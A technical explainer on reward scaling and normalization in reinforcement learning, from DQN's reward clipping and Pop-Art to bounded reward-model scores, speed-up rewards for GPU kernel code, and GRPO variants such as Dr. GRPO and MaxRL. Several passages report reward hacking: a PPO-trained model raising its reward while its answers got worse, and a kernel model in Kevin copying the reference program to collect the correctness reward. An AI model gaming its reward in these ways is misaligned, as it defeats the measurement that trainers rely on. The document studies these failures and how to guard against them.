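DQN (deep Q-network), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learned many Atari games with a single set of training settings. It predicts the future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The games score on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that under plain gradient descent, doubling the values a network has to predict quadruples the updates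 to its lower layers, because the prediction errors and the output weights that carry them backward both double. The Adam optimizer offsets only part of such differences.

DQN therefore cut every reward to between −1 and +1. The ghost then counted for 1, and so did a dot, which is worth 10 points according to *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent maximized how often it scored instead of how much, which can reverse the order of two strategies:

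| Strategy | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eat 50 dots | 500 | 50 |
| Eat 20 dots and one 1,600-point ghost | 1,800 | 21 |

With clipping, an agent gets the same reward for a strike in bowling as for knocking down a single pin. Clipping still worked well overall because many Atari games give frequent points for good play.

### Normalizing the learning targets with Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art to learn from the original rewards. Its name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network's last layer computes a normalized prediction $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the output of the layer below, and the actual prediction is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b) + \mu$. For each new target $Y$ (the reward plus the predicted value of what follows), the method takes three steps:

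1. It updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the running mean and standard deviation of the targets.
2. It changes the last layer to $w_{\text{new}} = \sigma w/\sigma_{\text{new}}$ and $b_{\text{new}} = (\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}$.
3. It trains the normalized prediction toward $(Y - \mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}$.

The second step leaves every actual prediction as it was:

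$$\sigma_{\text{new}}(w_{\text{new}} \cdot h + b_{\text{new}}) + \mu_{\text{new}} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) + \mu$$

Without it, one large reward would change the predictions for every situation in the game. Because the statistics change before the network learns from the target, even a huge reward produces a limited error. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, the normalized target stays between −100 and 100.

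Pop-Art made gradient sizes much more similar across 57 Atari games. For 95 percent of the games, the typical size varied by a factor of less than 100, compared with almost 10,000 under clipping and more than a million with raw rewards. The effect on scores was mixed, with Pop-Art doing at least as well as clipping on 32 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership for a quick bonus, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the agents' short planning horizon of about a dozen seconds.

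Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) later compared clipping, Pop-Art and raw rewards in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that learns a policy and a critic together. Clipping had a significant lead over Pop-Art across the Atari games, although Pop-Art did much better on several, such as Centipede. Raw rewards did very poorly. Hessel and colleagues suggest that aiming for frequent rewards may itself help learning in these games.

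They also ran the agents on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning them. An agent with Pop-Art and other adaptive components did much better than one with clipping and other Atari-specific settings. This is little evidence that clipping does harm, because all rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping at −1 and +1 has no effect.

### Squashing and return-based scaling

A squashing function compresses large values but keeps their order. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, used a signed square root:

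$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\big) + 0.01\,z$$

The squashing function turns 10 into 2.4, 100 into 10 and 1,600 into 55. Pohlen and colleagues apply it to the predicted sum of future rewards instead of to each reward. The trainer converts the prediction for the next state back to the original scale, adds the new reward and squashes the sum. This keeps the best policy the same in games without randomness.

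When outcomes are random, squashing can favor safe choices. A certain 600 points becomes 29.5 after squashing, while an even chance of 0 or 1,600 points averages 27.5, so the agent would take the 600 even though the gamble is worth 800 points on average.

Pohlen and colleagues' agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games, but it also learned from human demonstrations and planned further ahead, so squashing explains only part of that result. Later large Atari agents, including *Agent57* (2020), adopted the squashing function.

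Return-based scaling, the method of Schaul and colleagues, divides each prediction error by a single number $\sigma$, where

$$\sigma^2 = \text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

Here $R$ is the reward at one step and $G$ is the total discounted reward from a step onward. The discount factor $\gamma$ varies because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. For episodes of $T$ steps with a discount close to 1 until the end, the variance of $\gamma$ is about $1/T$, so the second term is roughly the average squared return divided by the episode length. Adding a constant to every reward changes this term but not the variance of the rewards.

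Return-based scaling uses statistics from all the data so far, while Pop-Art uses recent data. The difference matters in Asterix, where the score counter resets at one million and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's scale jumped repeatedly and performance collapsed each time, while return-based scaling stayed stable. Return-based scaling also produced the gain described earlier for agents that learn ten value functions at once. With a single value function, clipping gave a higher mean score than any other method.

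### Rewards that grow during a task

Rescaling can also hide small rewards that an agent needs to learn from first. In *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Thangarajah (2021) built a game that starts as Pong and, once the player scores ten points, switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond Pong, probably because the first Atlantis rewards made it divide everything by a large number, which left almost no signal for improving at Pong. Squashing eventually made some progress. Both methods essentially failed in a version of Pong whose rewards double with each point the player scores.

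Dann and Thangarajah instead split each reward into several parts, each between −1 and +1, with the higher parts used only for large rewards. If the parts cover ranges of width 1, 2 and 4, a reward of 6.5 fills the first two and 87.5 percent of the third. The network learns to predict each part separately, so it can still learn from small rewards when others are much larger. Agents trained this way made considerable progress in both games.

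Experiments in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) suggest that no general solution exists yet. Luo multiplied the rewards in small test games by different factors. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, a standard policy-and-critic agent scored 0.002 on a scale where 1 is the best possible play, and adding Pop-Art raised this to 0.996. With very small rewards, both versions scored near zero. Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search, scored at least 0.8 in a simple game called Catch at every multiplier tested from 0.001 to 1,000. In a longer version of the game, the range of multipliers it could handle shrank from six powers of ten to three.

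These methods mostly help the critic, the network that predicts future rewards, so they matter for language models trained with one. GRPO has no critic, but it still needs safeguards against outliers and against scores that stop reflecting quality.

### Bounding the scores of a reward model

Reward models for language models learn from human preferences, and their scores usually have no upper limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a bounded version called Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the answer's score $r$ with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer from the starting model:

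$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

This sigmoid function gives the probability that the reward model would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer with the same score as the reference gets 0.5. Raising the score by one point from there adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from four points above the reference to five adds only 0.01. The policy learns quickly at first and later gets little extra reward for extreme scores. Fu and colleagues average over ten reference answers by default but found that one is enough.

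They tested PAR while training Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method that uses a critic. With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. In a similar run, a user asked for a price comparison between a Caribbean trip and one to Las Vegas, and the model praised the Caribbean at length without giving any prices. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model to the starting model, after adjusting for length:

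| Treatment of the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The clipped version probably failed because its limits rise with the scores, so the policy can keep raising its reward. Fixed ceilings on the raw score did help, and lower ceilings helped more.

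The case for a ceiling is that very high scores are poor evidence of quality. In these experiments, the reward model's preferences matched the judge's until its preference for the new answer over the reference reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a score about 1.4 points higher than the reference's. PAR weakens the incentive to score above that point but does not remove it, since its slope at 0.8 is still 64 percent of the maximum.

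PAR helped less under GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell during training from about 0.68 to about 0.52 with raw scores and to about 0.62 with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, raw scores ended slightly ahead, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. Fu and colleagues think this is because much of PAR's benefit comes from making the critic's task easier.

GRPO's normalization also undoes part of the squashing. If four answers score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference, PAR gives them rewards between 0.982 and 0.999. GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which produces advantages of −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. The sigmoid still changes the relative spacing of the rewards, but the update is about as strong as with raw scores.

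A hard ceiling gives all answers above it the same reward, which removes the incentive to improve further. If 90 percent of rollouts reach the ceiling, 43 percent of groups of eight contain only tied rollouts and provide no learning signal. These ties do little harm if higher scores no longer mean better answers, but they discard useful information when the score accurately measures program speed, since a program that runs ten times faster is better than one that runs four times faster.

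A ceiling can also change which policy has the higher average reward when each rollout gets only one reward. Suppose the reward is a program's speedup over a reference. One policy always writes programs four times as fast as the reference, while another writes programs ten times as fast in half its rollouts and only matches the reference in the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 5.5 compared with 4, but a ceiling of 5 lowers its average to 3 and leaves the first policy's at 4.

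### How recent systems score faster programs

The table shows the eight programs from the start of the section under different treatments. The logarithm is $\log_2(1+s)$ for a speed-up of $s$, and wrong programs count as zero.

| Program | Raw score | Signed square root | Logarithm | Ceiling of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.42 | −0.52 | −0.86 | −1.22 |
| Same speed | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.45 |
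| 2 times as fast | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.06 | +0.32 |
| 3 times as fast | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.14 | +1.09 |
| 100 times as fast | +2.64 | +2.63 | +2.50 | +1.86 |

The square root barely helps with an outlier this large. The ceiling does the most for the good but unexceptional programs.

Several systems that train models to write fast code for graphics processors combine such treatments. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) takes a logarithm of the speed-up and cuts it off at 4, which corresponds to 16 times the speed. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for code that compiles, 1.0 for correct results, and up to 1.5 for speed:

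$$\min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\; 1.5\big)$$

Doubling the speed earns a reward of 0.375, and the reward reaches its ceiling at four times the speed. Because the logarithm is squared, the reward rises more and more steeply up to a speed-up of about 2.7, so it is mostly the ceiling that limits the rewards for outliers. Speed-ups in training usually stayed well below the ceiling, and changing its exact value had little effect.

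Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, replaced the raw speed-up with four reward levels. Wrong code gets −1 and correct code gets 1. Correct code gets 2 if it takes at least 5 percent less time than PyTorch's ordinary version, and 3 if it also beats PyTorch's compiled version by that margin. They chose levels because some programs are much easier to speed up than others, so a raw speed-up partly measures how easy the problem was. They report that the levels worked significantly better than the raw speed-up.

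The reward gave no extra credit for beating the compiled version by more than 5 percent, yet the trained model's code ran on average 2.1 times as fast as that version on the KernelBench test. This is also evidence against the worry about ties. Techniques that reliably make code more than 5 percent faster may often make it much faster. The result does not show how fast the code would have become with more reward levels.

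Bounding the reward does not make the measurements reliable. *CUDA-L1* (2025) found that the running time of the same program varied enough to disturb training, so it groups repeated measurements, takes the median of the group averages, and rounds the speed-up toward 1. A ceiling also does not prevent cheating that earns a reward below it. In *Kevin* (2025), the model copied the reference program and collected the reward for a correct answer at the original speed. *Kevin* added a check that gives such copies a reward of 0.

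### Reward clipping is not ratio clipping

PPO and GRPO also clip something, but it is not the reward. For each token, they compute the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the current policy and under the policy that generated the rollout. With an advantage $A$, they maximize

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If $A$ is positive, the token gets no further push once it has become 20 percent more likely, and if $A$ is negative, the push stops once it has become 20 percent less likely. This keeps the trainer from changing the model too much based on one batch.

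Ratio clipping leaves the reward and the advantage unchanged. The ratio $\rho$ is 1 at the start of each batch, so an extreme reward has its full effect on the first step. Gradient clipping shortens an update that is too long, but the outlier still determines most of the update's direction. Some trainers that use length penalties clamp a correct answer's advantage at zero, which is also separate from clipping the reward.

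### Before setting a limit

The designer can start by scoring a sample of answers from the starting policy on each type of task. If many already reach the planned limit, the limit will create ties among them from the start of training. If only a few do, they are worth reading and measuring again, since timing errors and exploits tend to be among the highest scores.

If score differences above the limit would matter to the user, a logarithm or a few more reward levels may be better than a hard ceiling. Comparing two existing models' average rewards with and without the limit shows whether the limit reverses their ranking.

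It also matters whether the code applies the limit before or after other adjustments to the reward. Suppose an answer scores 7, the ceiling is 5, and a length penalty subtracts 1. Clipping before the subtraction gives 4. Clipping afterwards gives 5, so the penalty has no effect. The limit should stay fixed during training, unlike the running limits that failed for Fu and colleagues. Researchers who log both the raw and the limited score can see when the policy starts to reach the ceiling and whether it keeps improving after that.

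## Normalizing pass-or-fail rewards within a group

GRPO rescales a pass-or-fail reward before optimization, even though the reward never exceeds 1 and so needs no ceiling. Subtracting the group's mean keeps the expected update pointing toward a higher pass rate. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much weight each prompt gets, and researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw.

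### The update from one group

Suppose $k$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct, with at least one correct and one wrong. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average of the directions $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the correct answers, and $\bar{s}_-$ the average for the wrong ones. A correct answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and a wrong one has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Summed over the group, $\bar{s}_+$ therefore has a coefficient of $k(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and $\bar{s}_-$ has the same coefficient with a minus sign. Because $k(G-k)$ equals $G^2\sigma^2$, the coefficient is simply $G\sigma$. Dividing by $G$ gives the average update:

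$$g \;=\; \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division, the same calculation gives $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$. Either way, the update moves the policy toward the correct answers and away from the wrong ones, and the division affects only how strongly. For a group of eight, the multipliers are:

| Correct answers | With the division | Without it |
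|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the division, a group with one correct answer has 66 percent of the multiplier of an evenly split group, compared with 44 percent without it. The multiplier is smaller even though the lone correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct answer in the evenly split group gets only +1, because the evenly split group has four correct answers.

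The identity is exact for the first update on a fresh batch, ignoring the KL penalty and the averaging over answer lengths. The size of the update depends on both the multiplier and how much the two average directions differ.

### What the division makes training maximize

In a very large group, the share of correct answers approaches the pass rate $p$, and $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The gradient of the pass rate itself is

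$$\nabla p \;=\; p(1-p)\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where the averages now cover all the correct and wrong answers the policy could give. This follows from the policy gradient formula, because the directions of all answers average to zero. Subtracting only the mean therefore produces $\nabla p$. With the division, the update becomes

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) \;=\; \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

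so GRPO climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ in place of $p$. Bay and Yearick credit this large-group result to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The arcsine objective is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a pass rate from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.19 to it, while raising one from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.10.

An objective's slope is the weight training gives to a small gain in the pass rate. The table compares GRPO with three alternatives. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, MaxRL aims to maximize the logarithm of the pass rate, and pass@8 training aims to maximize the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

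| Objective | Weight at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| $\log p$ (MaxRL) | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| pass@8 | 5.6 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

Multiplying a whole row by the same factor acts like changing the learning rate, so only the ratios within a row affect how training divides its effort.

All four objectives rise with $p$, so a policy that solves every prompt maximizes each of them. They can differ on an update that helps one prompt and hurts another. Suppose an update would raise the pass rate on a hard prompt from 5 to 6 percent and lower it on another from 50 to 48 percent. The average pass rate would fall, and so would Dr. GRPO's objective. GRPO's objective would rise slightly, because the gain of about 4.6 × 0.01 on the hard prompt is more than the loss of about 2 × 0.02 on the other. MaxRL's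 objective would also rise, with the gain far outweighing the loss.

### Dividing by the mean

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes a method, MaxRL, that maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the probability that a language model answers correctly. This objective follows supervised training, where an image classifier, for example, learns by maximizing the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Unlike the classifier's probability, the pass rate can only be estimated by sampling answers.

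The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, which equals the average direction of the correct answers. A trainer can estimate it by summing the directions of the correct answers in a group and dividing by their number, $k$, instead of by the group size, $G$. To reduce noise, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the average direction of all the answers. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by that mean. Groups with no correct answer produce no update.

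Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the mean leaves a multiplier of $1 - k/G$ for a group with $k$ correct answers out of $G$. In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.875 with one correct answer and 0.5 with four, so unlike in GRPO, the group with the rare success has the larger multiplier.

A finite group can't estimate $\log p$ fully, because it says little about prompts that the policy almost never solves. To work out what it does estimate, Tajwar and colleagues write the logarithm as a series:

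$$\log p \;=\; -\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^j}{j} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla \log p \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{j}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}j$$

The second equation holds because $(1-p)^j$ is the chance that $j$ answers all fail, which is 1 minus pass@$j$. Training on the raw pass rate keeps only the first term. Averaging over the correct answers in a group of $G$ gives exactly the first $G$ terms in expectation, and the version with the subtraction gives the first $G-1$.

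With $T$ terms, the weight on a small gain is $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$. At a pass rate of 5 percent, the weight is 6.0 for groups of eight, 10.7 for groups of 16, and almost 20 for groups of 128. Larger groups therefore change MaxRL's objective as well as making its updates less noisy. When training maximizes the raw pass rate, larger groups only reduce the noise.

### Training for the best of several answers

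A user with a reliable checker can sample several answers and keep one that passes. Pass@K measures success in this setting. For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is max@K, the expected highest reward among $K$ answers.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, derive an advantage for both. For each answer, the trainer computes two averages over the other answers in the group:

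1. The average best reward in sets of $K$ answers that include this one.
2. The average best reward in sets of $K$ answers that leave it out.

The advantage is the first average minus the second. Suppose $K$ is 4 and one of eight answers is correct. A set then succeeds exactly when it includes the correct answer, so that answer's advantage is 1. If four of the eight are correct, 34 of the 35 sets that leave out a given correct answer still succeed, so that answer's advantage is only 1/35.

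| Method | One correct answer in eight: correct, wrong | Four correct in eight: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.875, −0.125 | +0.50, −0.50 |
| GRPO | +2.65, −0.38 | +1.00, −1.00 |
| MaxRL | +7.00, −1.00 | +1.00, −1.00 |
| pass@4 | +1.00, −0.14 | +0.03, −0.03 |

An earlier method, PKPO, credits each answer with how much it improves on the best of $K-1$ others. This credit is correct on average but never negative, which adds noise. MaxPO, by Takashiro and colleagues, subtracts a baseline that makes the advantages in each group add up to zero. In training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MaxPO had 77.4 percent less gradient variance than PKPO. Its pass@256, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, was 2.4 percent higher on that model and 5.2 percent higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

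Pass@K gives little reward for further improvement once a few attempts are usually enough to solve a prompt. At a pass rate of 50 percent, pass@8 is already 99.6 percent, so raising the pass rate further adds almost nothing to the reward. A user who asks for one answer still gets a wrong one half the time.

### How group size changes the weights

GRPO's weights of 4.6 and 2 assume very large groups. Smaller groups are more often silent and give a less accurate estimate of $\sigma$, which shrinks the average update. Bay and Yearick derive an approximate rule for the group size at which GRPO's average update comes within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the large-group update:

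$$G \;\geq\; \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

The rule is too low for small groups and extreme pass rates. The exact sizes are:

| Pass rate | 90% of the large-group update | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

With a group of eight, the update is 93 percent of its large-group size at a pass rate of one half, but only 54 percent at a pass rate of 5 percent. GRPO's weight therefore falls from 4.6 to 2.5 at 5 percent, but only from 2 to 1.9 at one half. A small gain on the hard prompt then counts about 1.3 times as much as the same gain on the medium prompt, instead of 2.3 times.

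The rule measures how closely a group follows the arcsine objective, so it does not show that larger groups are a better use of rollouts than more prompts.

On the Big-Math problems, in the large-group limit, prompts with pass rates below 10 or above 90 percent get 24.7 percent of the total update with the division and 13.9 percent without it. The division lowers the share for prompts with pass rates between 40 and 60 percent from 22.8 to 17.5 percent. The shift was much smaller in Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, where the extreme prompts got 17.0 percent with the division and 14.3 percent without it.

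In the same simulation, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of that gap may come from step size. The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update at a given learning rate.

### Bias or adaptive step size

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They regard the extra weight this division gives to very easy and very hard questions as a bias. It is one if the aim is the highest average pass rate, since GRPO follows the gradient of a different objective. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by answer length, which they think may encourage progressively longer wrong answers, so results for the complete method do not isolate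 the effect of dropping the standard deviation.

The argument for keeping the division is that it gives each prompt a suitable step size. Gradient methods can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simplified policy, the curvature of a prompt's pass rate $p$ is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, so it is smallest for prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1. In a neighborhood around the current policy, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the standard deviation of pass-or-fail rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps to prompts with smaller curvature bounds.

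The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, fixed features for every answer and no interaction between questions. Under these conditions, GRPO has a better convergence bound than the same method without division by the standard deviation if the average standard deviation over prompts and training steps is below 0.4. A single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.4 at a pass rate of 20 or 80 percent, so the condition is more likely to hold when many prompts are easy or hard. The method with the better bound may not train faster in practice.

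These two views are compatible. If training can eventually solve every prompt, the weights mostly determine how quickly it does so. If improving performance on one prompt worsens it on another, the weights also determine which prompt gets priority. The assumption that prompts do not interact excludes this second case.

Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that largely separates the two effects. It selects each question with probability proportional to its reward standard deviation, then divides the update by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update still points toward a higher average pass rate.

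### An estimation error in mixed groups

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a separate issue, that the group mean is biased in the groups that produce updates. Only groups with both passes and failures produce updates, so a group of eight needs at least one success, or an observed pass rate of at least 12.5 percent. On a prompt with a true pass rate of 5 percent, the observed rate in these groups averages 14.9 percent, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are too low. On easy prompts, the baseline is too low and the advantages are too high.

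Yang and colleagues note that the error is zero on average if silent groups are included, and the expected gradient does include them, as zeros. When the trainer subtracts only the mean, the average update from groups of eight is $7/8$ of $\nabla p$ however hard the prompt is, so the error within mixed groups does not shift training away from hard prompts. Replacing silent groups through dynamic sampling does not cause such a shift either, because a hard prompt's mixed groups give larger updates than its average group, but the trainer keeps fewer of them.

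With the division, the error does affect the balance. If the trainer used the true pass rate of 5 percent, a correct answer would have a normalized advantage of 4.36, but in a group of eight the advantage cannot exceed 2.65. This is why GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts is smaller in small groups.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction that compares each prompt's difficulty with a running estimate of the model's ability and gives harder prompts more weight. They report that it consistently improved GRPO and its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. This supports giving hard prompts more weight, but it isn't evidence that the average gradient was wrong, because reweighting prompts can help even when the gradient of the pass rate is correct.

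### Comparisons in which normalization made little difference

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 answers per prompt and tested three versions that all subtract the prompt's mean reward. One then divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, one divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch, and one does not divide. The three performed similarly, and the researchers chose the batch version for their recommended method, ScaleRL, because it was marginally better and has a sound theoretical basis.

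Dividing by the batch's standard deviation scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so it keeps Dr. GRPO's equal weights. Some trainers also subtract the batch's mean, as in the formula in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025). A group whose answers all pass then gets positive advantages if the batch's mean reward is lower, so the group contributes to the update.

Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to their runs to separate how fast a method improves from the pass rate it eventually approaches. They concluded that normalization mainly affects the speed. By contrast, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61.

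*Magistral* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, also reports no significant difference in test performance or growth in answer length between normalizing by group, normalizing by minibatch (a smaller set of rollouts used for one update) and not normalizing.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) compared four variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, on a 1-billion-parameter model learning grade-school mathematics. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 percent. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9 and 54.4 percent in its two runs, and standard GRPO scored 52.6 percent in one run. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, so Dr. GRPO's lead may be chance. The choice of prompt mattered far more. The untrained model solved 0.08 percent of the problems with no examples in the prompt and 18.3 percent with three.

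Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write formally verified programs. Early runs, which were not a controlled comparison, showed no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

Small groups help explain these results. In the Big-Math simulation with a group size of eight, the division moves less than 3 percent of the total update to extreme prompts, a shift that would be hard to detect in a few training runs.

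### Comparisons in which normalization mattered

Tajwar and colleagues report much larger differences for MaxRL. They trained a small model on a million different mazes, using between 4 and 128 rollouts per maze. MaxRL did better with 4 rollouts than a method that only subtracts a mean did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts each, and tested both on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-answer accuracy in all eight comparisons. In seven, it had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the untrained model. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to get the same benefit from repeated attempts.

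MaxRL can start more slowly than GRPO. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, while MaxRL overtook it after about 30 and kept improving. Hou's comparison of MaxRL with the other variants lasted 80 steps of 32 questions, less than half a pass through the training set, which is too short to show a lead that appears so late. Hou also measured only single-answer accuracy, and MaxRL's clearest gains are in repeated sampling.

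The model's size may also matter. Ge and colleagues found that, at 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than either no normalization or a single scale for all prompts. The gain appeared in the middle of training, when pass rates varied most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable, although IS-GRPO kept a small lead.

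In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in competitive programming. They multiplied the contrast between correct and wrong answers by $p(1-p)^\alpha$, which gives Dr. GRPO's weights when $\alpha = 1$ and the same relative weights as pass@2 when $\alpha = 2$. Their 7-billion-parameter model did best with $\alpha = 2$, which raised pass@k by about 5 percent over subtracting only the mean. The 32-billion-parameter model did best with $\alpha = 1$. They suggest that smaller models have more to learn from hard problems.

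They explain this as a tradeoff between information and noise. If all problems are equally informative, the best weighting favors problems of medium difficulty, where groups contain enough correct and wrong answers to compare. Focusing on hard problems is worthwhile only if the model learns enough from its rare successes to make up for the noise. As the model improves, it also has fewer hard problems left to learn from.

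Their method, FADE, therefore changes the weights during training. It uses $\alpha = 3$ while the average pass rate is below one third and gradually lowers it to 1 as the average approaches 60 percent. It also strengthens the push away from wrong answers once the model's outputs become too uniform. FADE reached its highest single-answer accuracy earlier than the best fixed weighting did, by 20,000 steps on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger one. Because FADE has two adaptive parts, this speed-up can't be attributed to the difficulty weighting alone.

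### What to decide before choosing

How people will use the model is a good starting point for choosing an objective. If they will take its first answer and every prompt matters equally, the average pass rate is the natural objective, and subtracting the mean, with or without a batch-wide scale, matches it. If a reliable checker will choose among several answers, MaxRL or pass@K fits better. For pass@K, $K$ should be close to the number of answers users will sample, since a larger $K$ gives up single-answer accuracy to improve success over more attempts than users will make.

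GRPO's division by the standard deviation is worth considering for routine tasks that must almost never fail. Raising a pass rate from 95 to 99 percent removes four fifths of the failures. Under the arcsine objective, this gain counts about three times as much as going from 50 to 54 percent, while under the raw pass rate the two count equally. MaxRL gives easy prompts hardly any extra weight, and pass@8 gives them almost no weight at all.

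Extra weight on rare verdicts also amplifies verifier errors. If the policy cannot solve a prompt, any pass is a mistake, and a lone false pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of +7 under MaxRL, compared with +0.875 when the trainer subtracts only the mean. GRPO has a similar problem on easy prompts, where a lone failure gets −2.65 even if the verifier wrongly rejected a correct answer. A designer should read some of the rare passes on hard prompts and the rare failures on easy ones before choosing a method that emphasizes hard or easy prompts.

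A fair comparison also needs a separately tuned learning rate for each method, because changing the divisor changes the size of the updates.

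## Normalizing graded rewards and sums of rewards

With a pass-or-fail reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation has a limited effect on the size of an update, because the standard deviation is never tiny when a group has both passes and failures. In such a group of eight, it lies between 0.331 and 0.5. With a graded reward, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero, so dividing by it can turn a negligible difference in reward into a full-sized advantage.

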